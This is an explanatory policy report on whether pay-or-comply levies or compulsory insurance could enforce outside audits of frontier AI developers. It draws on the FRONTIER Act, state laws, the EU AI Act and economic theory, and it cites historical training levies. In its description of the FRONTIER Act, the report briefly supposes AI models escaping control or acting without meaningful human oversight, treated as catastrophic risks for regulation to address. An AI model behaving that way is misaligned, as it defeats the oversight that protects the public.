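# Pay-or-comply levies and mandatory insurance as tools for AI developer safety obligations

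## The duties on AI developers and the two instruments

A pay-or-comply levy is a charge that a firm can avoid, in whole or in part, by meeting a stated duty. If the firm pays instead, the payment lawfully replaces the duty. In some American cities, for example, the builder of a block of flats must provide a set number of parking spaces or pay the city for each missing space. The charge per unit of unmet duty is called the buy-out price. Under mandatory insurance, the law requires people or firms to buy cover for harm they may cause to others. Drivers, for example, must have car insurance, and those who cannot get it may not drive.

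Pay-or-comply levies come in two designs. In a levy-grant scheme, every firm pays and can claim money back for approved activity. In a levy-exemption scheme, only firms that don't meet the requirements pay.

Governments have mostly used pay-or-comply levies and mandatory insurance on large groups of firms whose activities are fairly well understood. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, and the harm that worries lawmakers most has not happened yet. Whether either tool suits these developers became a practical question in 2026, when lawmakers began to require outside audits of them.

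### Four kinds of payment

A levy is easy to confuse with other sums that a regulated firm hands over. The test is what the payer still owes afterwards.

- A builder who pays the parking levy owes the city no parking spaces.
- A restaurant that pays a supervisory fee, which funds the hygiene inspectors, must still keep a clean kitchen.
- A driver who pays a speeding fine has paid a sanction. The fine does not make the speeding lawful, and a court can take away the licence of a driver who keeps doing it.
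- A driver who pays an insurance premium has moved a possible loss to the insurer. The duty to drive carefully stays where it was.

In practice a sanction can come to work like a levy. If a fine is small and predictable, a firm can budget for it and carry on. The legal difference then depends on whether the authorities can do more than collect the money, such as by getting an injunction (a court order to comply).

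### Liability, judgment-proofness and moral hazard

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others. A firm that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to take care even where no regulator has told it what to do.

That reason weakens when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. On that basis, it would turn down a $50 million safeguard that eliminated the danger. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

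Compulsory insurance is one answer. An insurer covering the whole $10 billion would charge a premium of more than $100 million, and could offer to waive most of it if the company installed the safeguard. This works only if the cover is broad enough, because every policy has a limit (the most it will pay) and most policies have exclusions (kinds of loss the insurer won't cover).

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the losses. Insurers counter it by inspecting the insured firm, tying the premium to the firm's conduct, and making the firm bear part of each loss. If an insurer does none of these, the public may be worse protected than under liability alone.

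### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

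The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it.

- Frontier developers are all those who train a model above the computing threshold. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Large frontier developers have also, over the past 36 months, taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must publish and follow a safety framework, register each year, and hire an outside auditor annually.
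- Very large frontier developers have passed $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

The auditor and the IVO do different jobs. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the findings, and neither party may hold a financial interest in the other.

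An IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. To apply that standard seriously, an IVO has to judge how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. An insurer would need to make the same judgments to set a premium. The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

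The July text is less clear about what a developer must do after a bad report. It penalizes developers that fail to retain an IVO, give it access or file the required reports. It sets no penalty for failing to carry out a recommendation, although it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

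The bill makes the IVO immune from suits over catastrophic losses from a model it has assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct.

Most breaches of the audit and verification duties carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that defies an emergency order faces up to $10 million a day, and individuals who do so wilfully risk ten years in prison. At $1 million a day, a very large developer that never retained an IVO could owe $365 million a year. That is about a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in that tier, which averages about $1.7 billion a year, but less than 1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, so the larger company could not just pay the fines instead of complying.

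These payments are sanctions. Under the bill, large developers also pay a supervisory fee to cover the cost of the registration system, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for late payment. The July text has no pay-or-comply option and no insurance requirement.

The bill covers few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, refers to a "handful" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and the top tier can be no larger than that. The top tier may also miss a company that belongs in it. Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still stay out of the top tier, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests. He also objects that officials can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so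 a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could fall outside the law.

As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law, and its text is still changing. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July text would stop states from imposing their own new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The revision would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly. However, its full text was not yet available at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

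*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats take over both chambers when the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one.

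### State laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier safety laws of the three states that have enacted them, California, New York and Illinois. All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its maximum fine is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

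New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must register with the state by that date, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review the developers' frameworks. The centre's $55 million comes from donations and capital rather than a charge on the developers.

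Illinois copied New York's fines in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026. The act also starts on 1 January 2027, but the yearly independent audit begins only in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this delay gives developers some time to build their compliance programmes. The audit duty falls on frontier developers who earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act. Illinois also charges developers a proportional supervisory fee to cover the cost of running the act, as the local station Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability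 bill* while the bill was awaiting signature.

A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois audit duty can reach, and a negligible share for the largest. An audit of a frontier developer could plausibly cost a good part of that sum. On financial grounds alone, a company might be tempted to pay the fine instead of being audited, so deterrence would have to come from persistent enforcement by the attorney general and the company's concern for its reputation.

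The state laws apply to few companies, probably not many more than ten, because a company must both train frontier models and earn half a billion dollars a year. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google and Meta almost certainly qualify as well.

### The European Union

The European Union reworked its AI Act in 2023 to cover generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models.

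Providers of these models have had four further duties since August 2025. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its hardware secure. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance. Its signatories commit to bring in independent evaluators in many cases, with exceptions such as when a developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

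Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million, 300 times the largest single fine in Illinois. The lower computing threshold also covers more developers than the American laws do, probably between ten and twenty-five.

### Voluntary assessors inside the companies

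Two developers have given outsiders internal access before any law required it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, much the same access as employees. The company likened them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

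OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Unlike bank examiners, these assessors are not backed by a regulator with legal powers over the company they examine. Their funding also differs from that in the statutory schemes. In its earlier evaluations, METR accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but no payment, whereas an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would normally get its income from the companies it assesses.

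## How a firm decides whether to comply or pay

A firm facing a pay-or-comply levy will usually choose whichever option costs it less. For example, it would comply if meeting the duty cost $3 million and the levy were $5 million, and pay the levy if those figures were reversed.

When a duty can be divided into units, a firm can comply with part of it and pay for the rest. Suppose a city requires ten parking spaces for a new block of flats but lets the builder pay $40,000 for each space it doesn't provide. The builder has room for six spaces at ground level, which cost $20,000 each, but the other four would have to go underground at $60,000 each. It builds six and pays the city $160,000 for the other four.

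An annual audit is harder to divide, so a developer has to compare the levy with the full cost of the audit. The auditor's bill may be a small part of that cost. Staff have to prepare documents and arrange access to the model, and the developer loses sales if the launch has to wait for the result. The developer can subtract whatever it gains from the audit, such as customers' trust or early warning of a fault. A developer that would have hired an auditor anyway doesn't need a levy to persuade it.

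### Three developers and a $100 million levy

An audit would cost three hypothetical developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, $20 million, $80 million and $400 million respectively, including the cost of launch delay. Cedar's figure is high mainly because its products sell so well. The audit itself costs $50 million, and a five-week delay loses the company $70 million of profit a week.

With a levy of $100 million, Ash and Birch have the audit and Cedar pays the levy. Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm each audit would prevent. Suppose first that each would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The levy then works as intended, because Ash's and Birch's audits are worth having, while forcing Cedar to have one would cost $300 million more than the harm it would prevent.

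Now suppose that Cedar's model is much more dangerous, and that auditing it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Cedar saves $300 million by paying the levy instead of auditing. The levy still produces two audits out of three, but those two prevent only $200 million of the $1.2 billion in expected harm that all three would have prevented.

Under a single flat levy, the frontier AI company that most needs an audit may well choose to pay instead. Delaying a release for an audit costs the most for the company with the best-selling model. That model will often be one of the most capable, and greater capabilities can make a model more dangerous.

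Raising the levy or setting it as a share of revenue changes the result. The table uses assumed annual revenues of $1 billion for Ash, $5 billion for Birch and $50 billion for Cedar.

| Levy | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Audit | Pays | Pays | $100 million |
| $100 million | Audit | Audit | Pays | $100 million |
| $500 million | Audit | Audit | Audit | None |
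| 1% of revenue | Pays | Pays | Audit | $60 million |
| 2.5% of revenue | Audit | Audit | Audit | None |
| $100 million or 1% of revenue, whichever is higher | Audit | Audit | Audit | None |

At 1% of revenue, the pattern reverses. Cedar would owe $500 million and choose the audit, while Ash would owe only $10 million and pay. A fixed minimum corrects this, much as the European Union's maximum fine is the higher of a percentage and a fixed sum. It would also cover a research venture of the kind King describes, which spends billions before it earns anything and would owe nothing under a levy based on revenue alone.

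The revenue a levy raises is a poor measure of how well it works. The $50 million and $100 million levies raise the same amount, although the larger one leads to one more audit, and the levies that lead to all three audits raise nothing.

The example so far leaves out the risk of a bad finding. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor will find a fault that costs $500 million to fix. That adds $50 million to the expected cost of its audit, bringing it to $130 million, and Birch now pays the levy too. Companies that expect bad findings have the most reason to pay, so the regulator loses the audits it would have learned the most from.

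### Why regulators offer a choice

The usual reason for offering a payment option is that compliance costs differ between firms and the regulator cannot see them. If the regulator asks, firms have an incentive to exaggerate. With a levy, the regulator doesn't need to know each firm's costs, because each firm compares its own costs with the same levy and complies if that is cheaper.

When Cedar pays the $100 million levy instead of undergoing the audit, the regulator learns that Cedar expects the audit to cost it more than that. The regulator can't tell whether the reason is a launch delay or a fault that Cedar doesn't want found.

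A payment option also limits the damage from a badly designed rule. Suppose the regulator had expected an audit to cost about $30 million per company, or $90 million for the three developers. Under a strict duty, they would spend $500 million in total. With the levy, they spend $100 million on audits and Cedar pays the government another $100 million, which it can use for something else. No company loses more than $100 million, however wrong the regulator's estimate was.

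The price of this protection is that the regulator no longer controls how many audits take place.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the MIT economist Martin Weitzman worked out when that loss of control matters. The paper, which has shaped much of the later debate over pollution taxes and quotas, compares two instructions that a regulator can give a firm. The regulator can set the quantity of clean air the firm must produce, or set a price that the firm receives (or avoids paying) for each unit of clean air it produces.

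A regulator that knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result by setting either a price or a quantity. In practice, it must choose before it knows the firm's costs. If it sets a quantity, the amount is certain but the cost may turn out to be too high. If it sets a price, the firm adjusts the amount to its actual costs, so the amount is uncertain.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is:

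Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

- Δ (delta) is the expected net benefit under the price minus the expected net benefit under the quantity. If it is positive, the price is better.
- σ² (sigma squared) measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. It is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate.
- C″ is the slope of marginal cost: how much more each unit costs than the one before. It is positive.
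- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit: how the value of each unit compares with the one before. It is negative, because each extra unit does less good.

The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. A price is better than a quantity if marginal benefits fall more slowly than marginal costs rise, and worse if they fall faster.

The formula applies to duties that can vary by degree, such as how many weeks of outside testing a new model must undergo. Suppose, for example, that the regulator thinks about 20 weeks is right. It can order 20 weeks, or set a price at which it expects the developer to choose 20. The actual marginal cost is equally likely to be $2 million a week above or below the regulator's estimate, so σ² is 4 (in millions of dollars squared). Each week costs $0.5 million more than the last, so C″ is 0.5. If the regulator sets a price, a developer with high costs therefore does 16 weeks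 of testing and one with low costs does 24.

Suppose that marginal benefits fall gently, with each week worth $0.1 million less than the last:

Δ = 4 × (−0.1 + 0.5) / (2 × 0.25) = 3.2

The price is better by $3.2 million because the 23rd week of testing does almost as much good as the 17th, so it makes sense to test more when testing is cheap and less when it is expensive.

If each week is instead worth $2 million less than the last, marginal benefits fall steeply:

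Δ = 4 × (−2 + 0.5) / (2 × 0.25) = −12

Now the fixed quantity is better by $12 million. The developer's flexibility still saves $4 million on average, but stopping at 16 weeks skips some very valuable testing, and the extra weeks in the cheap case add little value.

A harm with a threshold is an extreme version of the steep case. Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution passes a certain level, and advises against trying to "fool around" with prices there. Another example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, so ordering the planes would be better, even at some extra cost.

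Testing could also have a threshold. Suppose it takes 20 weeks of testing to discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Under the price, a high-cost developer would stop at 16 weeks and miss this capability.

This argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If the regulator thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 weeks, the expected marginal benefit of testing is constant across that range, B″ is zero, and the price is better by $4 million. Frontier AI is probably closer to this case, because there is no agreed amount of testing that makes a model safe. But a developer that pays to skip an audit entirely does no outside testing, which is below any plausible threshold. The argument therefore supports a firm minimum, with prices used, if at all, for testing beyond it.

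Cedar's case raises another difficulty, because the formula assumes that costs and benefits vary independently. If they tend to be high together, a price leads developers to cut back on testing just when it would do the most good. Weitzman shows in a footnote that this reduces the price's advantage by the covariance of costs and benefits (a measure of how closely they move together) divided by C″. With a covariance of 3, the reduction in the testing example is $6 million, which turns the price's $3.2 million advantage into a $2.8 million disadvantage even when benefits fall gently.

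A price also has a greater advantage when many firms with unrelated costs contribute to the same total, because high-cost firms do less, low-cost firms do more, and the surprises partly cancel out. In the steep example, ten such firms would turn the $12 million disadvantage into a $2.4 million advantage. Frontier developers are few and use similar technology, so their costs probably rise and fall together. A more basic problem is that an extra audit at Ash does nothing about a dangerous model at Cedar, whereas one power station can cut sulphur dioxide in place of another.

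The numbers above are only a rough guide. Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, point out that comparisons of this kind assume straight-line marginal costs and benefits, and they use curved functions estimated from data instead. The straight-line assumption fits especially poorly when there is a true threshold.

The basic test may still apply when several governments regulate the same problem. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each jurisdiction should compare the slopes of its own marginal costs and benefits, as long as the uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions. That condition looks doubtful for AI, since California, New York and the European Union largely regulate the same companies.

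### A quantity rule with a price ceiling

A regulator can combine tradable pollution licences with charges, as Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. The regulator issues a fixed number of licences. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a charge on the excess, and a firm with unused licences receives a smaller subsidy for each one.

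Suppose a regulator issues 1,000 licences, each allowing one tonne of pollution. It charges firms $50 for each tonne above that limit and pays them $10 for each tonne below it. If preventing a tonne of pollution costs $30, firms keep to the 1,000 tonnes. If it costs $80, they pay the charge and pollute more. If it costs only $5, they pollute less and collect the subsidy. Pollution therefore departs from the limit only when costs are far from what the regulator expected.

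A pay-or-comply levy on audits would have the first two parts of this design, a required quantity and a price ceiling, without the trading or the subsidy. Its effect would depend on how often firms reach the ceiling and pay instead of having the audit. If the levy were $100 million, Cedar would pay it in an ordinary year. If it were $1 billion, the expected harm that the audit would prevent, Cedar would have the audit unless doing so became unusually expensive. For instance, if a shortage of auditors delayed its launch by six months, the delay would cost about $1.8 billion. Cedar would then pay the levy, which on these figures would be the right outcome because the audit would cost more than the harm it prevented.

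Setting the ceiling this way requires an estimate of the harm, which is the hardest number to find. Regulators also have little experience to draw on. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, note that regulators have rarely used the more inventive schemes economists have designed to control pollution when firms know more about their costs than the regulator does.

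### Prices and sanctions

Weitzman asks how to get the right amount of something. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which a person pays for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which is imposed for doing something the law forbids.

Under a price, a firm's cost rises gradually as it does more of the priced activity, whereas under a sanction the cost jumps at a legal limit. The firm owes nothing until it crosses the limit, then faces the full penalty. If that penalty is large, almost every firm stays within the limit, so making the penalty somewhat larger or smaller has little effect, while moving the limit has a large one. Changing a price does affect behaviour, because some firms are always close to the point where complying and paying cost the same. In the example, cutting the levy from $100 million to $75 million would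 lead Birch to pay it instead of doing the audit.

*The Carrot and the Stick*, a 1985 review in the magazine *Regulation*, sums up Cooter's advice to lawmakers. Officials should set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity there should be. They should use a sanction if they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm in each case.

Officials cannot reliably measure the expected harm from leaving a particular frontier model unaudited, but they can more easily decide that every model above some threshold should have an audit. Cooter's rule therefore favours a sanction, though not overwhelmingly, because officials also don't know exactly what a good audit should contain.

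Cooter also offers a way to tell prices from sanctions when a law is unclear. A price usually varies with the harm done but not with the payer's state of mind, while a sanction often depends on whether the person acted deliberately and need not vary with the harm. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms for individuals who wilfully defy an emergency order are clearly sanctions. A flat $100 million audit levy would resemble a price because it would not depend on the developer's state of mind, but it would be a badly designed price because it would not vary with the harm either. Cedar would pay the same for skipping its audit as a developer with a far safer model.

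### When a fine becomes a price

People may also change their view of a duty once it has a price. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of the 17th week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

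The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published results.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two possible explanations but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that the fine led parents to believe nothing worse would happen if they were often late. Before the fine, they didn't know what the centre would do, and it might even have refused to keep their child. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, but felt free to buy it once it had a price.

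One critic, the economist Ariel Rubinstein, set out his objections in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005). Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with changes he had suggested, including permission to phone the managers and ask about the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that lateness again rose in the six centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. This time they had records for each family, which showed that the increase was largest among those who had often been late before the fine.

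The second study supports the first, but the same researchers ran both, in the same kind of setting and with the same small fine. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tested the idea differently in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no charge for skipping the task, some faced a low charge, and some faced a charge proportional to the extra work. Any charge went to the partner.

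On average, the charges did not change how many people did the task, because selfish participants complied more when there was a charge and those who cared more about others complied less. When the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the second group complied more, presumably because the payment now looked like a punishment rather than compensation.

Larger penalties can deter. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found, partly from Israeli data, that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. The Israeli fine was around 1,000 shekels in 1998, a hundred times the day-care fine. Drivers also already knew that they were breaking the law, so a higher fine did not suggest that the conduct had become acceptable. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made parents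 arrive on time.

None of these experiments involved large companies, and guilt may influence a company less than it influences a parent who keeps a teacher waiting. The explanation based on information applies to companies more easily. A developer that refuses an outside audit today can't be sure of the consequences, which might include losing customers or provoking a stricter law. Letting developers lawfully pay a levy instead of being audited would remove much of that uncertainty. If the levy were low, some developers that now accept outside scrutiny voluntarily might pay instead.

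## Deciding what counts as compliance: training levies

The three developers in the earlier example could either have an audit or pay the levy. In practice, a firm may also be able to describe something it already does as compliance. Whether this works depends on how the law defines compliance and who checks. Several governments have tried levies that let employers either train their staff or pay, so these are a good place to see this happen.

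Governments adopt these levies to make employers contribute to training that they could otherwise benefit from for free. A company that trains a welder may lose her to a competitor that spent nothing on training and can therefore offer a higher wage. If enough companies expect this, they all train too little.

### The rules of Australia's Training Guarantee

Australia's Labor government introduced the Training Guarantee in 1990, while it was restructuring industry and reforming industrial relations. A pilot survey in 1989 had found that only 22% of employers spent anything on training. Smith and Billett (2004), in *Mechanisms for increasing employer contributions to training*, say that this survey and some international comparisons were a significant part of the government's case.

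The scheme used the levy-exemption design, and the tax office ran it. The Parliament of Australia's *Training Guarantee (Administration) Act 1990* covered employers with an annual payroll of at least A$200,000, a threshold that rose each year with average earnings. The ACTU's *New national skills levy so employers help pay* (2025), a press release from Australia's national union federation, instead refers to businesses with an annual turnover above A$500,000, but the Act's test was payroll.

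Each year, an employer worked out what it owed in three steps.

1. It multiplied its payroll by the minimum rate, which was 1% for the first two years and 1.5% after that.
2. It added up its eligible training spending and subtracted any subsidies or reimbursements.
3. If the second figure was lower than the first, it paid the difference to the tax office.

At the 1.5% rate, for example, an employer with a payroll of $800,000 had to spend $12,000. If it spent only $8,000, it owed $4,000.

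The buy-out price was therefore one dollar for each dollar of missing training. Unlike the levy, training gave the employer something for its money, but the employer also needed records to support its claim. For an employer with a payroll of $200,000, the paperwork could easily cost more than the levy, which was at most $2,000 in the first year.

An eligible training programme had to be mainly about work skills and "structured", meaning that someone with suitable qualifications or experience had designed or approved it. Before it began, the employer also had to identify the skills, the teaching method, and either the expected outcomes or a way to tell whether productivity had improved. The definition did not require anyone to check afterwards that participants had learned anything.

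Employers could count a wide range of costs, including the wages of trainees and trainers, travel, meals, accommodation, child care, rooms and equipment. They could also count the cost of planning the training and running the accounting systems that tracked it.

Suppose a factory with an $800,000 payroll already had a supervisor who spent two hours a week, 40 weeks a year, showing ten workers how to use its machines. If the workers earned $15 an hour, their wages for those hours came to $12,000, the amount the factory had to spend on training. Informal coaching didn't count, because the Act excluded general supervision and work experience. But if a qualified person wrote the sessions up in advance as a programme of instruction and closely supervised practice, the factory could claim the full $12,000 and owe nothing, even though the workers might learn no more than before.

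This is relabelled spending, and it could be legal. The Act let the tax office disregard an arrangement with another person if its main purpose was to reduce the charge. That rule would not obviously apply to an employer that had simply documented its own training.

The tax office also had little chance to notice, because employers assessed themselves under the Act. An employer that believed it had spent enough filed nothing unless the tax office asked. Only employers that owed the charge had to file a statement, and the tax office accepted their figures as the assessment unless it chose to reopen them. Employers that were unsure could ask a registered industry training agent to certify a programme, and the certificate bound the tax office for two years. Late payers owed an extra 20% a year.

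The Australian Parliament changed the definitions of eligible spending and eligible programmes in the *Training Guarantee (Administration) Amendment Act 1991*, which also exempted "outstanding trainers" from the charge. It changed the definition of eligible programmes again in the *Training Guarantee (Administration) Amendment Act 1994*.

### What happened to spending and training

The table uses national employer surveys, as Smith and Billett report them. Each survey covered July to September, so the 1990 survey covered the scheme's first three months, and the 1996 survey period began on the day the scheme's abolition took effect.

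| | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers spending on training | 22% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Spending as a share of payroll | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Private sector only | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Spending per employee | $133 | $163 | $191 | $186 |
| Training hours per employee | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Between 1989 and 1993, training spending as a share of payroll rose by about a third, but the hours of training hardly changed. The cost of an hour of training rose roughly 40%, from about $24 to $34, while pay per employee rose by only about a tenth. Some of the increase may have paid for better training, and some was probably spending that employers had always done but had only now started to record, but the survey data can't be used to separate the two.

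The scheme probably had some effect on spending. The increase came almost entirely from private employers, while public employers, which already spent more than twice the minimum, stayed at a little over 3% of payroll. The increase also came during a recession, when companies often cut training. However, about half of the private increase had happened by the scheme's first three months, so employers either reacted very quickly or had begun to spend more for other reasons.

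It is less clear that the scheme persuaded many new employers to train. The table shows an increase from 22% to 25%, but a later release from the Australian Bureau of Statistics puts the 1993 figure at 22.6%.

Surveys of workers also gave mixed results. The share who had taken an in-house course, the category closest to what the Act rewarded, fell from 34.9% in 1989 to 31.3% in 1993, while the share who had received on-the-job training rose from 71.8% to 81.8%.

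Training fell after the scheme ended. The Bureau found that the number of employers providing it fell most sharply among those with fewer than 100 staff, where a legal minimum was most likely to have made a difference. Employers that still trained in 1996 spent more per employee than those that trained in 1993. But average training hours also fell well below their 1989 level, and because the scheme had added almost no hours, its end can't explain all of that decline.

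Smith and Billett report two evaluations from the time. Baker (1994) found little firm evidence that the scheme had contributed significantly to the rise in spending. Teicher (1995), in *The Training Guarantee, a good idea gone wrong*, concluded that it had not raised training for most employees in any significant or lasting way. Teicher did see some benefits inside companies. Having to record training made managers more accountable for providing it, made it easier for them to judge whether it worked, and raised its status.

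### Why Australia dropped the scheme

Employer groups objected mainly to the cost of compliance. Many businesses thought keeping the records cost far more than paying the levy, and many people believed that small firms often just paid. Critics also complained that the scheme measured the quantity of training and ignored its quality. Others objected that companies spending more than the minimum would cut back to it, but Smith and Billett found little evidence of this.

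The scheme's image suffered too. Newspapers ran stories about "rorts", an Australian word for abuses of a system, and the tax office's involvement made the scheme feel like a punishment. Some of the people Smith and Billett interviewed thought it had got training onto company boards' agendas, and that the government should have reformed it instead.

Australia's Labor government suspended the scheme in mid-1994, a few months after the last amendments. The Liberal–National coalition won the election of March 1996, and the *Education and Training Legislation Amendment Act 1996* repealed the scheme from 1 July. Hampson (2002), in *Training Reform*, describes a broader retreat from government intervention in training in these years. He attributes the retreat under the coalition to tight budgets and employers' short-term interests.

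### Britain, France and Quebec

Britain's Industrial Training Act of 1964 was a response to skill shortages and complaints that some companies poached workers others had trained. It set up a training board for each industry. The boards collected a levy, usually less than 1% of payroll, and paid grants for training they approved. A company could recover money by fitting its existing training to the board's grant rules. Large companies with training departments found this easier than small ones, which resented the paperwork.

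In the 1970s, the government changed to a levy-exemption scheme, in which a company escaped the levy if it satisfied its training board that it trained enough for its own needs. This reduced paperwork, but a company that already met its own needs could comply without training any more workers, which did little for an industry short of skilled workers. In 1981, the Thatcher government moved to abolish most of the boards and return to voluntary training, although construction kept its levy. Marsden (1995), in *A phoenix from the ashes of apprenticeship?*, dates the decline of British apprenticeship from the mid-1960s. The levy didn't stop that decline, but it may have slowed it.

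France adopted its rule in 1971, after unions and employers agreed that adults should have a right to further training. Companies had to spend a set share of their wage bill on training or pay the difference. The share changed over time. *Underinvestment in Employer Training* gives it as 1.4%, while Smith and Billett, writing later, give 1.5% for companies with more than ten workers.

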